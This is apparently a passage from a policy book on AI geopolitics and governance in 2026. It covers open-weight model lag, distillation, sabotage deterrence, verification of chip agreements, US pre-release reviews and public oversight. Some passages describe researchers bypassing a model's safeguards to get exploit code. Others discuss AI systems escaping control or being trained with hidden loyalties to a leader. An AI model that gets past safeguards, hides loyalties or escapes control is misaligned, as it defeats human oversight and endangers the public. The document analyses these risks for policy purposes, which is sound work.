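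### How far behind China is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so on this measure China leads America in open-weight models by about three months.

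Other estimates vary by subject and evaluator. The table compares Raschka's figure with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Evaluator | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
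| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | General | The best at the time | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figures suggest that Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had since narrowed by its tests.

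Models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. In July the American and British institutes tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 hacking tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it never managed the most severe kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump made by Claude Mythos Preview.

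All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a race to superintelligence would be between models that nobody outside the companies has tested.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have kept up partly by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

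Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own innovations in model design. The columnist She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Neither point rules out distillation, since a company can design its own model and still train it on another's outputs, and the new defences may not stop every attempt. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who calls distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

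Followers who copy the leader can't easily overtake it. If Chinese progress depends mostly on American models, an American slowdown would slow China too. A politician can't consistently claim both that China only copies and that it would race ahead if America paused. The race argument against strict rules is much stronger if Chinese companies could make the same progress alone.

### What a short lead means for a national licence

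American companies' lead of 93 days leaves room for some strict rules. If a law halted development for a month of tests, they would keep two-thirds of that lead, but a ten-month review like the one for new drugs would last more than three times as long as the lead itself. If a law delayed only a model's release, the company would lose sales but not its lead in research, since it could keep working on the next model. Such a law could also apply to foreign companies that sell in America, as the EU's AI Act does to those that sell in Europe.

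The larger problem is that a national licence gives only temporary protection from a dangerous model. If regulators block an American model because it is too good at hacking, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download may match it four to seven months later. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer keep such abilities away from malicious users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 has already turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

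AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models. That is a good reason to require a licence to protect against cyberattacks, as long as somebody does the repairs. It is a weaker reason to require one to protect against biological weapons, because those defences take much longer to prepare.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once a model's weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power may be one, because the largest open-weight models are too big to run on an ordinary computer, and a cloud provider could refuse to run them for unknown customers.

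### Whether China would slow down too

China already has stricter rules than America for public chatbots, including the security assessments that Loesel describes. But officials have used its 2023 measures largely to control models' output, and the measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a company from building a superintelligence for its own use. A Chinese standards committee listed loss of control among the risks of AI in a 2025 framework, but the framework is only guidance.

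On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse is one of the commerce ministry's aims. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The controls cover exports, so they wouldn't slow development within China. They could help other countries if they kept dangerous model weights off the internet, but the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

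Chinese companies sometimes hold back models by choice. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work. The delay was short, since by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

The United States and China have talked about AI several times without limiting how capable a model may be. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Reuters reports that at talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

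It is also doubtful that China has been racing towards superintelligence. A 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on investment supported the idea of such a race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports agree that Chinese experts expect gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Alibaba's roadmap is some evidence of a race, though it describes one company's ambitions rather than a national programme.

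Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it would persuade China to race too. China may not match an American pause, but these points are reason not to treat its refusal as certain. In a coordination game, an offer to pause together is worth making even if the other side will probably decline.

### Whether coming second is worse than disaster

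*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the strongest reasons to fear losing the race to superintelligence. The only country with superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might escape nuclear retaliation by finding its rivals' nuclear submarines or building a reliable missile defence. The paper compares its power over other countries to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs.

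They don't conclude that a country should race. They fear that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". On the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

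Winning the race might also bring less than its advocates expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the project, and that current security couldn't stop a determined state from doing either. Very fast self-improvement might give one country a huge lead, but it would also raise the chance that no country controlled the result. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a useful product or weapon.

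In the first payoff table, where the danger is only 10%, racing while the rival holds back beats holding back too only if the prize is worth more than about 67. A country that expects a modest prize therefore has reason to hold back if its rival does, even when the danger is low. Accidents also reduce the prize. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

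A country has good reason to fear coming second if a rival could turn a short lead in AI into lasting control of the world. But that would require AI that improves itself very quickly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. Those most worried about losing the race therefore have the most reason to fear that their own country would lose control of its AI if it won.

### Checking an agreement

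A country can hold back more safely if it can check whether its rival is doing the same. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI moratorium without verification would be equally unenforceable, because armies want the abilities it would forbid.

Inspectors could start by counting the most advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them. They would register each chip at the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said. But small errors matter. If a country has a million H100-type chips and inspectors lose track of 5% of them, the missing 50,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, six times California's threshold for a frontier model. Smuggling makes such errors likely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate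 hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, and a government that holds the chip might be able to extract the key.

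In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check what the chips are doing. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspections of data centres could confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect trade secrets. They call this speculative.

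Some violations would escape all of these methods. Inspectors can't detect that a researcher knows a better training method, and a small cluster looks like any other computer room. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model, so from outside it looks much like serving customers. Inspectors also couldn't easily tell how capable an unreleased model was without testing it, which its owner would resist.

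An agreement doesn't need perfect verification. In the example with 50% danger, each country had to be 71% sure that the other would hold back. If the danger were 70%, being 33% sure would be enough. Large projects, which are the most likely to produce superintelligence soon, are also the easiest to find.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rather rely on threats than trust. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control, so each would sabotage the other's project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The attacks would escalate in steps:

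1. Spies learn what the rival's AI project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They say this standoff already exists, and want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance what would provoke each step. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial one by mistake.

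If the threat worked, America could adopt strict rules without fearing that China would reach superintelligence first, because China would expect to lose any project that came close.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that threatening sabotage would deter a country from racing. One of their objections is that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up roughly where it would have been had it stopped voluntarily, so it might as well try. In the first payoff table, racing alone is worth 90 and holding back is worth 60. If sabotage only returns the racer to 60, it loses nothing by racing, however likely sabotage is. If sabotage leaves it with 20, because it has wasted its money and started a wider conflict, the threat works once the chance of sabotage exceeds 43%. Deterrence therefore depends on doing more damage than is needed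 to stop the project, which makes it more dangerous.

Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which an attack would be justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress, so one might attack too early or too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better methods will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

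Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They say that fully automated AI research would clearly justify sabotage, and would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact thresholds, as it has against cyberattacks on America's power grid. Their point about the race is fair, but announcing a readiness to attack could still make a mistaken attack more likely. Their threshold is also already blurry, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies but not yet all of it.

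Mazarr wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies better able to withstand AI-driven attacks and accidents. He also wants America to hide, disperse and fortify its AI facilities so that a first strike could not succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify theirs, because each side's ability to stop the other depends on those facilities staying vulnerable. Hidden and scattered data centres would also be much harder for treaty inspectors to count.

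## Who should hold the power to decide

Hiding data centres from foreign inspectors would also hide them from a country's own citizens. A state can tighten its control of AI while the public sees less, though people often treat government control and public oversight as the same thing. Control is the government's power over what companies build and release. Public oversight is the ability of citizens, legislators and judges to find out what officials and companies are doing, and to stop it. In 2026 the US government gained a lot of control over frontier models, with very little added public oversight of how officials used it.

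### The parts of public oversight

Oversight has five parts:

- Published rules: companies and citizens can read what the government requires before it acts.
- Reasons: officials explain each decision in enough detail for somebody to dispute it.
- Legislative authority: a statute grants the power and limits it.
- Judicial review: a company, or anyone else the decision harms, can ask an independent judge to overturn it.
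- Public information: people learn what happened, including how a model did in its tests, even if nobody sues.

California's SB 53 provides a fair amount of oversight but very little control, while drug approval provides a lot of both. The Manhattan Project had control but almost no oversight. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate investigation into wartime spending, got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb only after he became president.

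A secret programme can still have some oversight. Congressional committees supervise the intelligence agencies in private, and since 1978 a special court has ruled on applications for foreign intelligence surveillance. These checks are weaker than public ones, partly because the court usually hears only the government's side, but they let someone outside the executive branch object.

### Four interventions in one summer

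Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register, instructs the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing.

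Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although press reports described the period as a wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long the partners' early access lasts. If the developer agreed, a model might never reach the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, that developers could decline to take part. So the order could give officials great influence or hardly any, depending on how much companies feared refusing.

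On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security teams. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

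Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is defending itself with this evidence, but the government has not published anything that would let outsiders judge between the two sides.

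The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also promised to look for security problems itself, tell officials about any misuse it found, and contribute to standards for later models.

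On 25 June, before that dispute was over, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems.

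CAISI then ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the administration gave OpenAI a "green light", and the company scheduled the public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

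The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the draft was not shown to the public. People who had attended briefings described parts of the framework for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026): it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models is odd for a scheme about hacking, since the best of them are only months behind closed models.

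### The fight over a seven-page document

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). An early release ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

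On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all of the remaining 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter, and the index turns out to be quite informative:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.
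- The record that the government cites on its legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which it is also withholding.

Officials were therefore clearing customers five weeks before the framework existed and were still doing so in September. The index doesn't show whether they refused anyone, or what would have happened to a company that ignored them.

The table scores each intervention on the five parts of oversight.

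| | Order of 2 June | Controls on Fable and Mythos | Limits on GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | In part, since the threshold is classified | None for AI models | None | None |
| Reasons | General ones | None in detail | General ones, through unnamed officials | General ones |
| Legislative authority | Cites no specific statute | Probably an export law of 2018 | None, as it was formally a request | Undisclosed |
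| Judicial review | The order creates no enforceable rights | Narrow | Hard, with no order to challenge | So far only a suit over secrecy |
| Public information | The text is public | Mostly from Anthropic | Mostly from OpenAI and leaks | Leaks and an index |

The controls on Fable and Mythos do best on legislative authority, but only on a generous reading. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that an export needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners, including those living in America, from a product. Congress wrote the law to control exports and did not consider when an AI model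 is too dangerous to sell.

The same law limits judicial review by exempting export control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic would therefore have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive branch on national security, and a company that wants its product back quickly may prefer to negotiate.

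### Security reasons and the charge of licensing

Officials had a serious reason to act. DW reports that they worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, using advanced models to find and exploit software flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one official as saying that the Anthropic model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. If a model can break into government systems, a short delay to repair them is sensible. A government also can't hold a public consultation about a security hole that anyone could exploit immediately.

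Some of the secrecy is justified. A published hacking test would soon be useless, because developers could train their models on it. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to learn which companies have the model and which banks or utilities don't. The government went much further in its letter of 30 October, claiming that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, takes a better position in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". Publishing who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal would not help hackers.

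Critics say the administration has created a licensing system and merely calls it voluntary. Adam Conner argues this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The think tank has long opposed Trump, and Conner's two articles count as one opinion, but others with different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the June order a de facto approval regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts after release.

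The charge is literally true of Fable and Mythos where foreigners were concerned, because the Commerce Department demanded an export licence. It is less clearly true of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. But the request came 13 days after the government had taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, so we can infer little from its consent about what it would have done freely. The evidence is thinner for the months since August. Licensing means that a company can't release a model without permission, and nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether any company has tried to.

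The secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, so some people suspected that the export controls were another punishment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while an appeals court upheld another under a different law. Both courts at least had a formal decision to review. Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but under a secret framework the Democrats might not find out if it did.

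Secrecy may suit the leading companies as well. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. A company with good access to the White House could gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a statute that treated it and its rivals equally. Companies that benefit from a rule rarely sue over it, so the public can't rely on them to challenge it in court.

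### What a statute could add

Most of the critics want Congress to handle the question, and few want the government to have no power at all. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The June directive hurt Anthropic, but the company still says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would give such a power a legal basis.

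Imagine a statute that allowed a ten-day suspension, required a public summary of the reasons within three days and a court hearing within seven, and let only a judge extend the order. The Fable case might then have gone like this:

1. On 12 June the commerce secretary suspends the model, exactly as happened.
2. By 15 June the public knows that the concern is a way round the safeguards, though not the prompts that achieve it.
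3. By 19 June Anthropic has shown a judge that weaker models can do the same thing, and the government has replied, in a closed session if its evidence is classified.
4. On 22 June the suspension ends, unless the government has persuaded the judge to extend it.

Users might have got Fable back nine days earlier. Or the judge might have found a good reason to keep it offline, and then far fewer people would suspect a grudge. The government could still have acted on the first evening. Judges could err either way, but they usually defer to the government on national security, so they would probably approve too many suspensions rather than too few.

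An override by Congress would add less protection than it seems to. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own chambers. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. A power that expires automatically is safer because the president needs somebody else's agreement to keep it.

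The First Amendment requires further safeguards, whether or not courts treat a model's parameters as speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors notices that called certain books objectionable, thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation, and mentioned possible prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to ban anything. The Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing someone's speech. Under these cases, officials could probably ask a company to delay a model because it can break into computers, but they could not hint that the review would go faster if the model's answers were more favorable to the president.

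Congress could make such hints harder to give by limiting the grounds for a restriction to a list of measured dangers, such as hacking ability, and by forbidding officials to consider the political slant of a model's answers. It could also require officials to record every request they make to a developer about a release, and to publish the record after a fixed delay. Without this requirement, the government could avoid all the statute's protections by making requests informally, as it did with GPT-5.6.

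### From regulation to a government project

Some people expect the state to do much more than review models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running some form of artificial general intelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that nobody would have let a private company improvise the atomic bomb. He also thought a government with a chain of command, courts and elections was safer than a chief executive with none of those. His prediction isn't due yet, and the interventions of summer 2026 fall far short of it. But an NSA threshold and officials who clear a company's customers are the sort of early steps we would expect if he were right.

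Aschenbrenner didn't expect the government simply to seize the companies. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Lockheed Martin. There are several milder forms of control:

- The government can attach conditions to its purchases, such as stronger protection against theft or vetting of staff.
- It can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers.
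- It can take a share of the company. In 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions.
- It can form a joint venture in which companies supply the researchers and the state supplies security and power.

A president can't take over AI companies without Congress. When Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Milder forms of government control also raise the question of who has the authority to decide, but less visibly. As a shareholder or large customer, the government can influence which models a company builds without issuing an order that a court could review.

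A single national project would have the advantage of ending the race between American companies. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, five teams with moderate enmity face a 40% chance of disaster when nobody knows how capable any team is. Suppose four of them are American and merge, leaving two teams. Even if the merger turns a commercial rivalry into a national one and doubles the enmity, the chance of disaster falls to 25%. But when everyone knows how capable every team is, it falls only from 54% to 52%, because the added enmity cancels most of the safety gained from having fewer teams.

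That model also leaves out what the winner does with its power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old protection against tyranny, the need for other people's cooperation. Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do that work, a few people could take power with hardly any help. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems that their makers have trained to have hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

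All three could arise in a company as easily as in a government. A company has no army, but it controls how its AI is trained, so it could more easily create hidden loyalties. Its internal checks may also be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A government already has the army and the police, and it can classify whatever it doesn't want people to know, but voters can remove it as long as elections still work.

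The choice between public and private ownership matters less than whether anyone outside the project can see what it is doing and refuse to cooperate. In 1946, for example, the US Congress took the atomic bomb programme away from the army and gave it to a civilian commission, which had a monopoly on nuclear material. It also set up a committee of both chambers with the right to be told what the commission was doing. The programme stayed secret and entirely in government hands, but it had much more oversight than during the war. A state AI project without similar oversight would be the most dangerous arrangement, because it would combine the powers of a government with the privacy of a company.

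Dividing control also creates a security risk. If three agencies and two companies each hold a copy of a superintelligent system, spies have five places to steal it from. A better division would keep the model in few places but require several independent bodies to agree before anyone retrained it, removed its safeguards or gave it a new kind of task. Courts and legislators would also need their own access to capable AI, since they could hardly supervise the executive branch if it alone had that access.

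### What polls show

Polls in America and Britain have found large majorities for stricter rules. The four polls below are from 2024 and 2025, before Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the government's interventions.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% worried more about not far enough, 21% about too far |
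| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid the development of smarter-than-human AI? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% backed fast development with little regulation |

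The samples are large enough that chance would move the results by only two or three percentage points. The wording of the questions matters much more. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign against superintelligence, and hardly anyone will say that a company should build something before it is safe. In their questions, neither group mentioned the cures that people might lose or the chance that China would go ahead anyway. Gallup's question is the most useful because it included a downside, slower development, which four-fifths of people were willing to accept. But Gallup didn't specify how much slower, and it combined AI safety with data security, which many people may care about for different reasons.

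None of these polls measures how much people care about the issue. Someone can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote only on the price of food. Supporting strict rules is also different from supporting more power for the president. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies.

Public opinion should carry a lot of weight in deciding how much risk to accept, but very little in measuring that risk. A poll can't establish whether a model that succeeds in 2 of 20 hacking attempts is dangerous. But experts have no special authority on whether much longer lives are worth a 5% risk of extinction, since everyone would bear the risk. Pollsters could ask about that tradeoff directly, for example whether people would wait a year for new medicines if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 5%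 to 4%. A citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of people hears from both sides over several weekends, would give more considered answers than a telephone poll.

Majorities shouldn't decide everything. A court should decide whether a particular company broke the rules, however unpopular the company is. A national majority also speaks only for its own country. A superintelligence built in America could kill or cure people anywhere, but the roughly 96% of people who aren't American aren't represented in Congress.
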